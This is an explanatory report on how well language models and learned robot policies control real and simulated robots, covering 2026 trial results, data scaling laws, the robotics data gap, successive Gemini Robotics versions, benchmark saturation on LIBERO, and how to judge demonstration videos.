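The Joint Research Team connected Astra to eight real robots, including single arms, arms with fingered hands, wheeled robots and a humanoid. Astra received no demonstrations, only written information such as joint limits and camera positions and, for some robots, advice about where to grasp. A person judged each result and held an emergency stop button.

Picking up rigid objects and putting them down worked in 17 of 18 attempts. Folding cloth worked in 2 of 4 attempts on one arm, and finding things with a wheeled robot worked in 9 of 23. Plugging something in, the example from the start of this report, failed in all 11 attempts on three robots. Written advice could change the result. One pair of fingered hands grasped nothing in three attempts, then succeeded in all three attempts after a person wrote out how the fingers should close.

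Astra also moved an arm just to get a better view, which learned policies rarely do. While one arm held a flower above a vase, its wrist camera showed only the stem. Astra moved the other arm until that arm's camera showed the mouth of the vase, and then put the flower in. People who teleoperate robots usually watch the scene with their own eyes, so their demonstrations contain few such movements.

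The hardware did not allow long runs of trial and error. When a gripper touched the table, the arm's protective stop usually ended the attempt. Repeated grasping stalled the finger joints of one hand and heated it to 62 °C, and an overheated torso ended both attempts at collecting flowers. The humanoid spent about 90% of each run waiting for the model, and a single manipulation attempt took more than an hour.

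A demonstration helps a great deal. Zhou and colleagues gave Astra five tasks on a two-armed robot, with five attempts at each. It succeeded in 10 of 25 attempts without a demonstration and in 20 of 25 after seeing one demonstration of a similar task. Two tasks improved the most, by 60 percentage points each. One was pouring a cup's contents into a drawer. The other was grasping a mango that was too long to grip lengthwise and had a peach beside it, where Astra went from no successes to three in five attempts.

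In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (He, Xie and colleagues, 2026), Astra wrote programs to drive a wheeled robot up to a lift button and reach for it. Giving Astra either a file describing the robot's geometry or the record of one successful simulated attempt cut the real robot's average time by about half. Each condition had only three attempts, and touching the button counted as success because the real button was too stiff to press reliably.

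Several failures could have caused damage. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the robot knocked over a shelf while swapping the fruit and vegetables on it. Their software checks whether the arm can make a movement, but not what the arm will hit on the way. Berman and colleagues tested language models on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. In one run, with a crosshair drawn on the camera image, Claude Opus 4.6 described a small bin as safely to the left of the crosshair, then steered the robot straight into it. The robot dragged the bin with one leg for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast steered the robot towards its target's reflection in a glass door until somebody stopped the robot.

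### Humanoids with someone else's balance

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks language models, published a test in which nine models each attempted ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. According to Laurente-Ticong, the models directed the robot by writing code while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task, during which it could save instructions for itself, and was then tested in unfamiliar scenes.

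GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. With partial credit, it scored 71.0 out of 100, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 57.5 and the original GPT-6 Astra at 46.1. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving the packages. None of them got any laundry into a washing machine, and they placed five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Whenever they lifted a box onto a shelf, they pressed it between the robot's palms. In a separate experiment, seven models at least once broke a dish that the instructions described as fragile.

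In Anthropic's July test, the models had to balance the humanoid themselves, and none could stand it up. In November, a controller balanced the same type of humanoid for them, so the 61 successes don't show that language models learned to control humanoids in four months.

The Galbot Team's experiments used one language model, Astra, throughout, and they show that its scores on a humanoid depend partly on the controller. When Astra chose speeds, directions and hand positions for controllers trained to coordinate the whole body, it beat the best published scores of three reinforcement-learning methods on 13 of 30 humanoid tasks. When it had to describe the motion of the whole body itself, as on the obstacle course, it failed to reach the goal in all five attempts. In a scripted walking test, faster steps alone raised the average score from 706 to 747 at the same commanded speed.

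### What carries over from text and images

Berman and colleagues describe Claude as a chat model with no robotics training. In a related post about robot dogs, Anthropic attributes its models' improvement to general scaling rather than concerted work on robotics. Astra's case is less certain because the outside groups that tested it could not inspect its training data, but its results are strongest where general knowledge of language and pictures should help most.

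Given spoken-style directions through a building, Astra reached the goal in 46 of 50 simulated routes using a single forward camera. The best specialised navigation policy that the Galbot Team tested reached it in 36. On household tasks that combined steps in unfamiliar ways and were absent from the training of the policy π0.5, Astra alone succeeded in 14 of 25 attempts and π0.5 in one. On single-step tasks that π0.5 had trained on, π0.5 succeeded 13 times and Astra seven.

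Zhou and colleagues found the same division across 164 simulated tasks. Astra succeeded in 73% of attempts at tasks that depend on understanding an instruction or a rule, and in 33–36% of attempts at tasks that need precision, rotation or a long series of steps. They also built 36 scenes in which the goal is obvious but the movement is awkward, such as passing a long bar through a narrow gap. Astra completed four of these without demonstrations and half with them, so demonstrations given as text, numbers and pictures can supply some of the missing skill.

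The format of the information matters here, as it did with Anthropic's cursor. On five tasks involving touch, Astra succeeded 14% of the time with cameras alone, 30% when it also received images from the touch sensors, and 50% when it received the same forces as numbers.

Moving an object within the hand was the skill that transferred least well. The Galbot Team started each test with the object already in a simulated hand's grip, and Astra had to keep turning it at a set speed. In the test with a block, Astra never dropped it but kept to the target rotation only 4.4% of the time, compared with 63.5% for a policy trained on that task. Turning an object requires some fingers to let go and take a new hold while the others support it, but Astra mostly kept the grip it had.

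Text and images can still teach a model something about movement. In the RoboLab tests, which involved picking things up and putting them down in simulation, Astra produced every hand position itself, with no learned policy to correct it, and nearly always succeeded. But contact, balance and speed depend mainly on controllers that other people trained or programmed, or on a simulator that pauses while the model computes.

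Roboticists disagree about how long that will last. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Understanding Robots that one large model could eventually do both the reasoning and the movement well. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubted that Astra would take over, because it is slow and reacts poorly to sudden changes. Astra is also too large to run on a robot, so a robot that relied on it would probably still need a small onboard model for when the internet connection fails.

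## Will robotics progress as language models did?

Companies could forecast how much a larger language model would improve before they paid for it. In 2020, researchers found that a language model's error at predicting text falls as a power law in the size of the model, the amount of training text and the computation spent. Some of these trends hold over more than seven orders of magnitude, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). For data, such a scaling law has the form

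E = k · D^(−α)

where E is the error, D is the amount of data, k is a constant and α sets how fast the error falls. Every tenfold increase in data multiplies the error by 10^(−α). If α is 0.1, that's a cut of about 21% each time.

The argument that robots will follow the same path has four premises:

1. Robot skill improves predictably with more data and larger models.
2. Companies can gather enough data.
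3. Knowledge from text, images and video transfers to physical action.
4. Robots at work supply further data, which improves them and puts more of them to work.

The premises can partly substitute for one another. For instance, if a lot of knowledge transfers, robots need less data of their own. Results from 2026 support the gains from data and transfer more strongly than sceptics expected a year earlier. They don't yet show that scale alone makes a robot reliable, and hardly anyone has measured what working robots add.

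### A thousandfold increase in data

The broadest test of the first premise is DYNA-2, a world-action model that Dyna Robotics (2026) announced in August. It learned from first-person video of people cooking, tidying, folding and assembling things. Topic Queue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports that software estimated the "actions" in this data from wrist position and signs that the hand was grasping something.

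Dyna trained versions on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million hours. Each larger set contained the smaller ones and kept the same mix of sources, so differences between the versions should come from the amount of data and not its kind. Dyna then tested each version in three ways. It measured the error in predicting human movements in 100 hours of held-back video, and the error in predicting robot movements in 39 tasks, before the model had trained on any robot data. Finally, it gave each version up to ten hours of robot data for each of 14 tasks and ran it on real robots. GMagazine gives these results from Dyna's technical report:

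| Hours of human video | Error, human movements | Error, robot movements | Mean score, 14 tasks | Turning a lockbox key | Untwisting a bottle cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.180 | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.057 | 0.174 | 28% | 0% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.056 | 0.124 | 45% | 0% | 40% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.054 | 0.117 | 53% | 90% | 50% |

The law that Dyna fitted to the human movements is E = 0.0691 · D^(−0.0184), with D in hours. It comes within about 2.5% of all four measured errors. A thousandfold increase in data multiplies the error by

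1000^(−0.0184) ≈ 0.88

which is a cut of only 12%. Halving the error at this rate would take more than 20 quadrillion times as much data.

For robot movements the exponent is −0.0713, so the fitted law gives a 39% drop in error over the same range. But the measured error hardly changed between 1,000 and 10,000 hours, fell by 29% on the way to 100,000, and then by another 6%. Dyna describes the improvement as smooth and predictable. The four points are good evidence that more data helps, but much weaker evidence that the formula can forecast the next step, because most of the drop came in one step. Dyna plans to reach 10 million hours, which will test the law's prediction that the robot error will fall by a further 15%.

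### Small gains in error, large gains in skill

The mean score on the 14 tasks rose more than 2.5-fold, while the error on human movements fell by about an eighth. This can happen in several ways.

Some of the error is unavoidable, because people reach for the same cup in different ways and no model can predict which way the next person will use. If 0.050 of DYNA-2's error were unavoidable, the avoidable part would have fallen from 0.012 to 0.004, or by two-thirds.

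The average error also covers every moment of a task, though success depends on only a few of them. Most of a recording shows a hand moving through empty air. The share of DYNA-2's predictions that fell within a tight tolerance rose by 51%, much more than the average error improved.

Small reductions in error add up over a long job. Suppose a job has 50 critical moments, the robot's errors follow a bell curve, and an error of more than two standard deviations at any of them ruins the job. The robot then fails at each moment 4.6% of the time and completes the job in 10% of attempts. If the squared error falls by 12% and the job tolerates the same size of error as before, the failure rate at each moment drops to 3.3%, and the robot completes the job in 19% of attempts.

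That doubles the success rate, but it is a smaller jump than DYNA-2's rise from 0% to 90% with the lockbox key. Perhaps a key has to be aligned so precisely that progress doesn't show in the success rate until the model is nearly good enough. If all 14 tasks count equally and the key task's score is simply its success rate, that task accounts for about 6.4 of the 8 points the average gained between 100,000 and 1 million hours of video. The other 13 tasks would then have gained less than 2 points on average. On five of the 14 tasks, a version trained on less video did at least as well as the million-hour one.

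Even if a company can forecast average skill, it may get little warning of a particular ability, such as opening locks. According to Topic Queue, the rise from 20% to 80–90% quoted in headlines about DYNA-2 applies to only one manufacturing task.

### How far does this get towards reliability?

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* measured success rates more directly. Its final model trained on over 100,000 hours of recordings from hand-held grippers, but to save computing the team studied the effect of data on subsets of about 20,000 hours. Each version then had the same further training on robots and was tested on four household jobs, such as storing shoes and tidying a sofa. The jobs were in the training data, but the rooms and objects were unfamiliar.

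The robot succeeded in 26% of attempts without the gripper recordings, 53% with 2,500 hours of them, 69% with 10,000 hours, and 75% with 20,000 hours. Success also rose with model size, from 61% at 2.6 billion parameters to 75% at 5.1 billion and 79% at 10.5 billion. Adding data improved the model's predictions of movements more than enlarging the model did, and the Xiaomi team concludes that the amount of data is the main bottleneck.

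Failures fell from 47% to 31% to 25%, which fits a power law with an exponent of about −0.3, so each doubling of the data removes about a fifth of the remaining failures. If this trend holds, cutting failures to 10% would take roughly 400,000 hours of recordings, and cutting them to 1% would take about 800 million. The second number is very uncertain because it extrapolates far beyond three measurements. An exponent of −0.4 would lower it to around 60 million. In either case, if a company only collects more recordings of the same kind, the last improvements will take far more data than the early ones.

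A *Nature Machine Intelligence* editorial (reprinted by Mobility Engineering Tech as *Will Generative AI Transform Robotics?*) describes a debate at a 2024 robotics conference in which the reliability problem came up. The editorial calls a success rate of 50% or even 75% without task-specific training impressive in a laboratory but unacceptable in the real world. In the debate, Chad Jenkins of the University of Michigan argued that robotics will always need models based on a physical understanding of the world. Having robots practice on their own failures, covered earlier, is another way to get the remaining improvement without hundreds of millions of extra hours.

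Other groups have also found steady gains from data. The company Generalist AI fitted a power law to over 270,000 hours of manipulation data, though its small models stopped improving, according to *Physical AI*. *EgoScale* (2026) found that a model's error in predicting human movements strongly predicted how well a real robot would do after further training, but it did not extrapolate beyond the range it measured. The Chinese company JD varied the amount of human video from about 5,300 to 53,000 hours and saw no levelling off. These results are unlikely to all be accidents, but the exponents and measures of success vary so much between studies that robotics still has no single law like the one for text.

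### Do larger models need fewer demonstrations?

Most robot policies start from fairly small vision-language models. In November 2026, Yu and colleagues tested a much larger one, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters. Their ScaleVLA takes its features from that model and trains only an action network on top. They compared it with models of 2 to 32 billion parameters, using the same action network design, demonstrations and amount of training.

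On LIBERO Goal, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, ScaleVLA succeeded in 87.8% of attempts after 10 demonstrations per task. A 2-billion-parameter model needed 50 demonstrations per task to reach 85.6%. With five, ScaleVLA succeeded in 77.4% of attempts and the other model in 39.4%.

Model size made up for missing demonstrations less well on LIBERO Long, where each task has several steps. ScaleVLA scored 75.0% with 10 demonstrations, while the small model scored 82.4% with 50. When every model had 50, ScaleVLA scored 86.8% and an 8-billion-parameter model scored 87.2%. A large model seems to replace demonstrations mainly when there are very few.

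Yu and colleagues also had a real two-armed robot pick up a phone charger, pass it from one hand to the other and plug it in. The 2-billion model succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts and ScaleVLA in 9 of 10. All the failures happened while plugging in the charger. Two equally good policies would differ by this much about 6% of the time, so the gain is likely but not certain. The two policies had similar errors on held-back demonstrations, another case where average error did not reveal a difference that mattered.

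When the team moved the charger or the power strip outside the usual range, ScaleVLA succeeded in 8 of 15 attempts and the small model in 5. The small model also triggered several safety stops because the arms didn't have enough clearance, while ScaleVLA triggered none.

A third policy took its features from π0.5, a much smaller model that had trained on large amounts of robot data. It succeeded in 8 of the 10 standard attempts and 7 of the 15 harder ones. On this task, training on robot data helped a small model nearly as much as greater size helped a model with no robot data.

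It isn't clear how much of ScaleVLA's advantage comes from size. The models belong to different families, with different training data. DeepSeek's model is a mixture of experts, which uses only part of its network for each input, and it gave the action network 568 vectors per observation instead of 212. Within one family, the larger model sometimes did worse. On scenes and objects that the researchers had changed, Qwen3-VL-32B succeeded 22.8% of the time and the 2-billion-parameter version 29.3%. In simulated kitchens, every model from 2 to 32 billion parameters scored between 43% and 46% with 100 demonstrations per task, while ScaleVLA scored 54.9%. If size were the cause, one would expect some gain from that sixteenfold increase. A cleaner test would train several sizes of one model on the same data, from small to very large.

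*The Curse of Precision* (2026) treats breadth (coping with new objects and instructions) and precision as largely separate, with precision limited by the manipulation data. But in the charger task, ScaleVLA inserted the plug more often and faster than the 2-billion model, although both used the same manipulation data, so better visual features may help with precision too.

### The 100,000-year data gap

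The best-known objection is that robotics has far less training data. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train vision-language models. The largest robot dataset reported by then contained about one year of data and had taken nearly a year to collect. At that rate, it would take about 100,000 years to match the vision-language models' training data. Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots and disputes only how soon.

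Jeannette Bohg of Stanford had given a still larger estimate in the 2024 debate, saying that robot data would have to grow 27-million-fold to match the data available for language. Bohg added that there was no fundamental obstacle to this. Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence put the gap at only 10- to 100-fold, comparing the company's data with the datasets used for multimodal training. Wing VC's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics* translates that gap into a target of about 1 million hours.

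These estimates differ by a factor of more than 100,000 because they compare different collections of data in different units. They all assume that a robot needs about as much data as some other kind of model used, rather than measuring how much it needs. But a policy that starts from a pretrained vision or video model doesn't have to learn everything from scratch.

By Goldberg's own measure, the gap has narrowed quickly. A year has about 8,766 hours, so:

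- π0's 10,000 hours of robot data come to 1.1 years, in line with Goldberg's figure for 2025.
- Xiaomi's 100,000 hours come to 11 years.
- DYNA-2's 1 million hours come to 114 years (Dyna's figure of 170 years counts only waking hours).

That leaves DYNA-2 short of 100,000 years by a factor of almost 900. But at the pace Memories.ai reported for its first month, one company would need 73 years to record that much activity, and ten companies would need about seven years.

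The comparison favours the optimists in one respect, because the largest datasets now show people instead of robots. Goldberg had estimated that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of footage, but rejected video because recovering exact finger and object movements from it seemed unlikely to be solved in the foreseeable future. DYNA-2 suggests that approximate movements are enough to be useful, at least when the footage is first-person and the robot is then trained on a few hours of its own demonstrations.

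Another reply relies on simulation. It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* starts from the assumption that training would take 70,000 years of data. In one experiment, researchers turned 10 real demonstrations into 1,000 simulated ones. At the same ratio, training would take 700 years of real data, which a thousand robots running continuously could record in less than nine months.

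This reply assumes that simulated hours are equal to real ones, which isn't true for manipulation. Goldberg points out that a simulator error of less than a millimetre can determine whether a robot carries a glass or drops it. Topic Queue reports on GAUGE, a test that compared three physics simulators with measured motion in 14 kinds of task. No simulator was accurate in all 14, and the largest errors came from sudden contact, fast-moving cloth and soft solid objects, which are also where robots most need extra data.

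Hours of real robot data also vary in usefulness. *Physical AI* notes that successive moments of a robot recording are so alike that much of a dataset acts like repeated data, and that thirty frames of a gripper moving slowly towards a cup carry less information than thirty words of text. According to the studies that *Teach and Grow* (2026) reviews, variety often helps more than volume. For this reason, the DROID project had 50 people across three continents record robots in realistic places, including students' homes, according to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*.

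Better training can also get more from the same recordings. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) kept the early layers of a vision-language model fixed during robot training, mixed in image captions, and trained three different action networks on the same features so that the features would not suit only one of them. The model then scored 49.5% on a simulated humanoid it had not seen in this stage, using a fifth of the available demonstrations, while NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 scored 47.6% using all of them. The number of years of data that robots still lack therefore depends on the training method as well as on data collection.

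### What video teaches, and what it leaves out

GPT-6 Astra's success at moving simulated arms suggested that knowledge from text and images transfers to action. Xiaomi's results show that this transfer can be far from sufficient in a small model. The version that never trained on gripper recordings had its vision-language model's knowledge and the same robot training as the other versions, but it failed every attempt at the shoe task. The version trained on 20,000 hours of recordings succeeded in 75% of attempts.

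Video appears to supply some of what text and photographs lack. In a second DYNA-2 experiment, Dyna kept video with estimated actions fixed at 50,000 hours and added video without estimated actions. As the added video grew from nothing to 50,000 hours, the error on robot movements fell from 0.340 to 0.120. The error on human movements did not improve, so the added video helped specifically with transfer to a new kind of body. It helped less when Dyna started with more video with estimated actions. Adding 750,000 hours without actions to 250,000 hours with them reduced the robot error only from 0.10 to 0.084.

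A model can also infer a kind of action from unlabelled video. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control*, describe how their LingBot-VA 2.0 does this with two networks:

ℓₜ = q(zₜ, zₜ₊₁)

ẑₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, ℓₜ)

Here zₜ is a compressed version of the image at time t. The network q compares two successive images and summarises the change in a short code, ℓₜ. The network f must reconstruct the second image from the first image and the code. Because the code is too short to hold the whole second image, it must record what changed, for example that a hand moved left and closed. These codes stand in for actions, so the model can learn from web video without recorded joint angles. It can adapt to a new robot task with 10 to 15 demonstrations.

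The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025), argues that no amount of video will teach humanoids dexterity, because video leaves out touch. In Brooks's account, learning from raw data transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language only after engineers had worked out which data to give the network. Speech systems, for instance, cut sound into short overlapping pieces and split it into frequency bands, using methods telephone engineers had developed to preserve what listeners need. Nobody has done the equivalent for touch, and humanoid companies mostly record how hands move, without the forces. Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match people's manual skill within decades.

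Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson's list of what demonstrations lack: force at the wrists, fine control of the fingers, a sense of touch, and precision better than about 1–3 cm. Folding towels and T-shirts requires none of these, which may be why so many robot videos show it.

The 2026 results count against the strongest reading of this argument. DYNA-2's human video contains no force data, yet the model turned a key and untwisted a bottle cap. ScaleVLA plugged in a charger using three cameras and the robot's own joint positions. These tasks require pushing or twisting against resistance, and the plug has a tolerance of well under a centimetre. But both systems also trained on robot demonstrations, which can contain some indirect information about force (see the section on copying), so the few hours of robot data may have supplied part of what the video lacked.

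Neither result comes close to human dexterity. One of Holson's challenges is to hang up a dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out and fasten one of its buttons. Another is to clean peanut butter off the robot's own hand. GPT-6 Astra's results with force readings showed that touch helps when it is available. Developers can fit robots with touch sensors and have begun to release models that use them. But the existing million hours of video contain no touch data, so a touch dataset has to start from a much smaller base. If fine manual work depends on touch as heavily as Brooks believes, the data gap for that work is still wide.

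### Data from robots at work

Goldberg's own solution is a "data flywheel", in which robots start work early and collect data as they go. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has sorted more than 100 million packages and gathered 22 years of robot data in four years, far more than the largest research dataset of the time. Its robots combine learned models with conventional engineering, and people help when a package falls. Waymo's robotaxis work on the same principle, with remote staff guiding a car through situations it doesn't recognise.

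Such data is plentiful but narrow. Twenty-two years of package-sorting data contain hardly any examples of handling laundry. Goldberg hopes to expand step by step into related skills, as Ambi did when it moved from sorting packages to stacking them. But narrow practice can also make a policy worse at other tasks, as in the simulated experiments described earlier, so a fleet that does one job may not become more general however long it runs.

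No scaling law yet describes a robot that keeps turning its experience into skills it can use on the next job. *Teach and Grow* divides the existing laws into three kinds, which describe how a policy improves with more data before deployment, how it changes with more varied training, and how extra computing helps during a single attempt.

Some evidence suggests that working robots would provide data the laboratory can't. Dyna's earlier model, DYNA-1, was already running in hotels, restaurants and laundromats when DYNA-2 came out. In Dyna's own building, both models met the quality standard nearly every time. At customer sites that neither had seen, DYNA-2 met it 87% of the time and DYNA-1 only 46%. The new sites exposed weaknesses that in-house tests had missed, and recordings of those failures are probably more useful than further recordings of success.

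Robots in use could record large amounts of data. If the roughly 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025 each worked eight hours a day, they would record about 2,300 years of activity annually, twenty times the size of DYNA-2's dataset. This assumes that their owners would share the recordings and that the robots would do varied work.

Language models skipped this stage because people had already written the text they were trained on. A robot has to be useful enough for someone to buy before its work produces any data. The cycle of deployment and improvement therefore depends on robots succeeding often enough for customers to accept them, in jobs varied enough to provide new kinds of training data.

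## How fast robot skill has improved

It is hard to tell how quickly robots' success rates have risen, because most laboratories choose their own tasks and tend to introduce new ones with each new model. Comparing two success rates measures progress only if both come from tests with the same task, kind of robot and definition of completion.

The history before 2025 is mostly about methods. In 2022, the language model in SayCan could break a household job into steps. By 2023, RT-2 could output movements itself and ALOHA could slot in a battery. π0 followed in 2024. By October 2026, *HuGe* (2026), a paper on training humanoids, could list folding clothes, inserting connectors, assembling small parts, setting a table and making coffee among the tasks that robot arms on a fixed base do by themselves. The list of tasks has clearly grown, but it doesn't show how often the arms succeed.

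RoboArena's ratings are closer to a common measure. In April 2026, DreamZero was rated 275 points above π0, so if the ratings work as in chess, it would win about 83% of comparisons between the two. But a policy can win a comparison by failing less badly, so a buyer can't tell from a rating whether the robot will finish the job.

### Four versions of Gemini Robotics

Google DeepMind released four versions of Gemini Robotics in twenty months, which makes it a good case to follow.

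| Announced | Version | What was new | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | First | Tabletop work with two arms | More than double the score of other VLAs on a test of unfamiliar situations |
| September 2025 | 1.5 | Planning, and transfer of skills between robot bodies | Planner had the best average on 15 tests of understanding scenes |
| July 2026 | 2 | Control of a whole humanoid | On-device model succeeded 53.3% of the time on one new robot, against 6.7% for its predecessor |
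| November 2026 | 2.5 | Evaluation on more than 200 laboratory tasks | Success rates 30–100% higher, movement 20–30% faster |

The last column uses a different test each time, so its results don't form a single trend. The 15 tests in September, for example, involved pointing at things and answering questions about pictures and videos, which a model can do without moving anything.

Results with the same object are not always comparable. *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world* (Parada, 2025) presented packing a snack into a ziplock bag as an example of what the first version could do. Sixteen months later, version 2 sealed a ziplock bag in only 40% of attempts. This does not show a decline, because sealing a bag is a different task from packing one, and version 2 used a humanoid's five-fingered hand, whereas the first version had trained mainly on a pair of arms with simple grippers.

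The September 2025 version mostly enabled robots to do longer jobs. Parada (2025), in *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*, describes a robot that looks up the local recycling rules and then sorts objects into the right bins. The July 2026 version added control of legs and fingers, and DeepMind published its success rates by task. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists them from DeepMind's charts, and Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* gives the same numbers. They appear below, alongside what each rate would be if version 2.5 had raised it by 30% or 100%.

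| Task | July 2026 | If 30% higher | If 100% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Five-fingered hands* | | | |
| Screwing in a light bulb | 36% | 47% | 72% |
| Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% | impossible | impossible |
| Tying a rubbish bag | 44% | 57% | 88% |
| Using a dustpan | 32% | 42% | 64% |
| Sealing a ziplock bag | 40% | 52% | 80% |
| *Two-fingered grippers* | | | |
| Picking up and placing | 74.2% | 96% | impossible |
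| Sorting tools into kits | 78.9% | impossible | impossible |
| Precise insertion | 89.6% | impossible | impossible |
| *Whole humanoid, picking things up* | | | |
| From a table | 68.4% | 89% | impossible |
| From the floor | 45.7% | 59% | 91% |
| From a shelf | 76.3% | 99% | impossible |

The same robot, using the same hand, succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a bulb and 36% of attempts to screw one in. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* offers the plausible explanation that unscrewing tolerates imprecision, while screwing in requires keeping the bulb aligned and applying torque at the same time. It also quotes a caption in which DeepMind concedes that "multi-finger dexterous manipulation remains challenging".

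The gripper scores look much better than the hand scores, but the grippers and hands did different tasks. A fair comparison would test both on the same task, using the same bulb.

All five hand scores are multiples of 4%, which would fit 25 attempts at each task. If that guess is right, 36% means nine successes, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 20% to 55%. The gap between screwing and unscrewing is far too large to be due to chance, but the order of the other four tasks may well be.

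The two right-hand columns are only calculations, since the November tasks may differ from July's. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that the success rate rose by 30–100%, depending on the task. This is a relative gain, so a robot that screwed in a bulb 36% of the time would now do so 47% to 72% of the time, and would still fail in at least a quarter of attempts. The rate can double only on tasks that the earlier version failed at least half the time, and it can't rise by 30% on tasks where it was already above 77%.

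The new tasks look harder. They include serving food with tongs, moving liquid with a pipette and tying a bow on a gift box. According to Infobae, DeepMind used its language model Gemini 4 Argon to generate thousands of simulations from a real scene and to help investigate why tasks failed. That may have shortened the gap between versions 2 and 2.5, which was only three and a half months.

### Counting failures

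Gains that start from different levels are easier to compare as cuts in the failure rate. The newer on-device Gemini model halved failures on one unfamiliar robot and cut them by nearly two-thirds on another. At new customer sites, DYNA-2 failed about three-quarters less often than DYNA-1. For the light bulb, version 2.5's range would mean a drop in the failure rate from 64% to between 28% and 53%.

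New generations of models have removed between a sixth and three-quarters of the failures. The companies ran these tests themselves, and companies are more likely to publish comparisons that went well.

A robot that fails half the time would need about six generations to reach 99% success if each generation halved its failures, and about three if each removed three-quarters of them. Both calculations assume that the last failures are as easy to remove as the first, which the scaling results in the previous section give reason to doubt. Even in one repetitive factory job, where version 2.5 reached 96%, Kanishka Rao of DeepMind expects the remaining 4% to be difficult, according to UA.News. Parada adds that developers have to choose between making a robot as accurate as possible in particular situations and making it able to do many different things. Success rates for specialised and general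 robots should therefore not go on the same graph.

### A benchmark that filled up

Unlike the Gemini series, LIBERO seems to offer a long record on a single test. Many laboratories report scores on its simulated tasks, which come in four groups of ten. Yu and colleagues list published averages of 76.5% for OpenVLA, 83.9% for CoT-VLA and 94.2% for π0. Their ScaleVLA reached 96.1% in November 2026, failing one-sixth as often as OpenVLA.

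But the test had become too easy to show much. Yu and colleagues' weakest policy, a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model with a new action network, averaged 90.7% with no robot training beyond LIBERO's own demonstrations. On LIBERO's Object tasks, all their policies scored between 97.6% and 99.4%.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, explain how a policy can score so well with so little skill. LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, with the same instructions, objects and surroundings, and only tiny changes in where the objects start. A policy can therefore pass by replaying roughly the movement it learned. The researchers took three policies that scored above 90% and began changing things:

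- They replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a tin of alphabet soup. Told to put the dressing in the basket, the robot picked up the soup.
- They removed the dressing altogether. The robot closed its gripper on the air where the bottle usually stood.
- They replaced the instruction with random letters. The robot put the dressing in the basket anyway.
- They moved the object. Beyond 0.2 units in the simulator, OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero. π0.5 lasted until about 0.4.
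- They joined two tasks that the robot could do separately, putting a bowl on the stove and turning the stove on. It consistently failed at the combination.

The third result also casts doubt on some of the good ones, because a policy that ignores its instructions will score the same when they are reworded. A stable score under rewording is therefore not evidence that the policy understands language. Zhou and colleagues therefore attribute much of the apparent robustness in their results to memorised movements.

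Newer policies are less brittle than older ones, but still very brittle. Yu and colleagues tested their LIBERO policies on altered versions of the tasks without retraining them. ScaleVLA's success on the Object tasks fell from 98.6% to 31.2% when the surroundings changed. Across three kinds of change it averaged 45.1%, while the smaller models averaged between 23% and 31%. Scores on the original tasks did not reliably predict even which model would do better on the altered ones. Qwen3-VL-32B scored higher than the 2-billion-parameter version on the original tasks, 93.6% to 91.2%, but lower on the altered tasks.

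These results do not prove that robots can only memorise. If the bottle is always in the same place during training, a policy can succeed without learning to locate it. π0.5, which was trained on more varied data, still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks after the objects were moved, while OpenVLA and π0 never did. Yu and colleagues changed objects and surroundings but did not move objects to new positions, one of the changes that caused near-total failure in 2025. Their 45.1% result therefore does not show how far the newest policies have overcome that weakness.

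### How to read a demonstration video

Most people judge robots by videos, but a video shows only that the robot did something once. How much more we can conclude from it depends on a few details that are often easy to check.

The number of attempts matters most. A robot that screws in a bulb 36% of the time will do it at least once in ten tries with a probability of

1 − 0.64¹⁰ ≈ 0.99

so a company with that robot and a free afternoon can almost certainly film a perfect performance. A stated success rate is much better, provided that the number of attempts comes with it. Nine successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 60% and 98%. With 18 in 20 the range is 70% to 97%, and with 180 in 200 it narrows to 85% to 93%. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) is a good example of how to report this. It specifies 20 trials for each of ten tasks, or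 200 for every kind of change to the scene. Simulation makes such numbers cheap, whereas on a real robot somebody has to reset the table 200 times.

Sped-up video can also make a robot look faster than it is. ScaleVLA's successful charger insertions took a median of 114 seconds. Played at ten times normal speed, that would look like about 11 seconds, roughly what a person might need. Cuts can hide delays too, and The Next Web notes that Gemini Robotics 2 pauses over moves that people make without thinking. If version 2.5's speed improvement means 20–30% less time, a two-minute job would still take 84 to 96 seconds.

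On video, a remotely controlled robot looks just like an autonomous one, because the operator can sit out of frame. The video still shows that the arms, hands and motors are good enough for the task, which leaves only the policy in doubt. Some robots work alone until they get stuck, and then a person takes over. Viewers therefore need to know how often anyone stepped in, as well as whether the robot was "autonomous".

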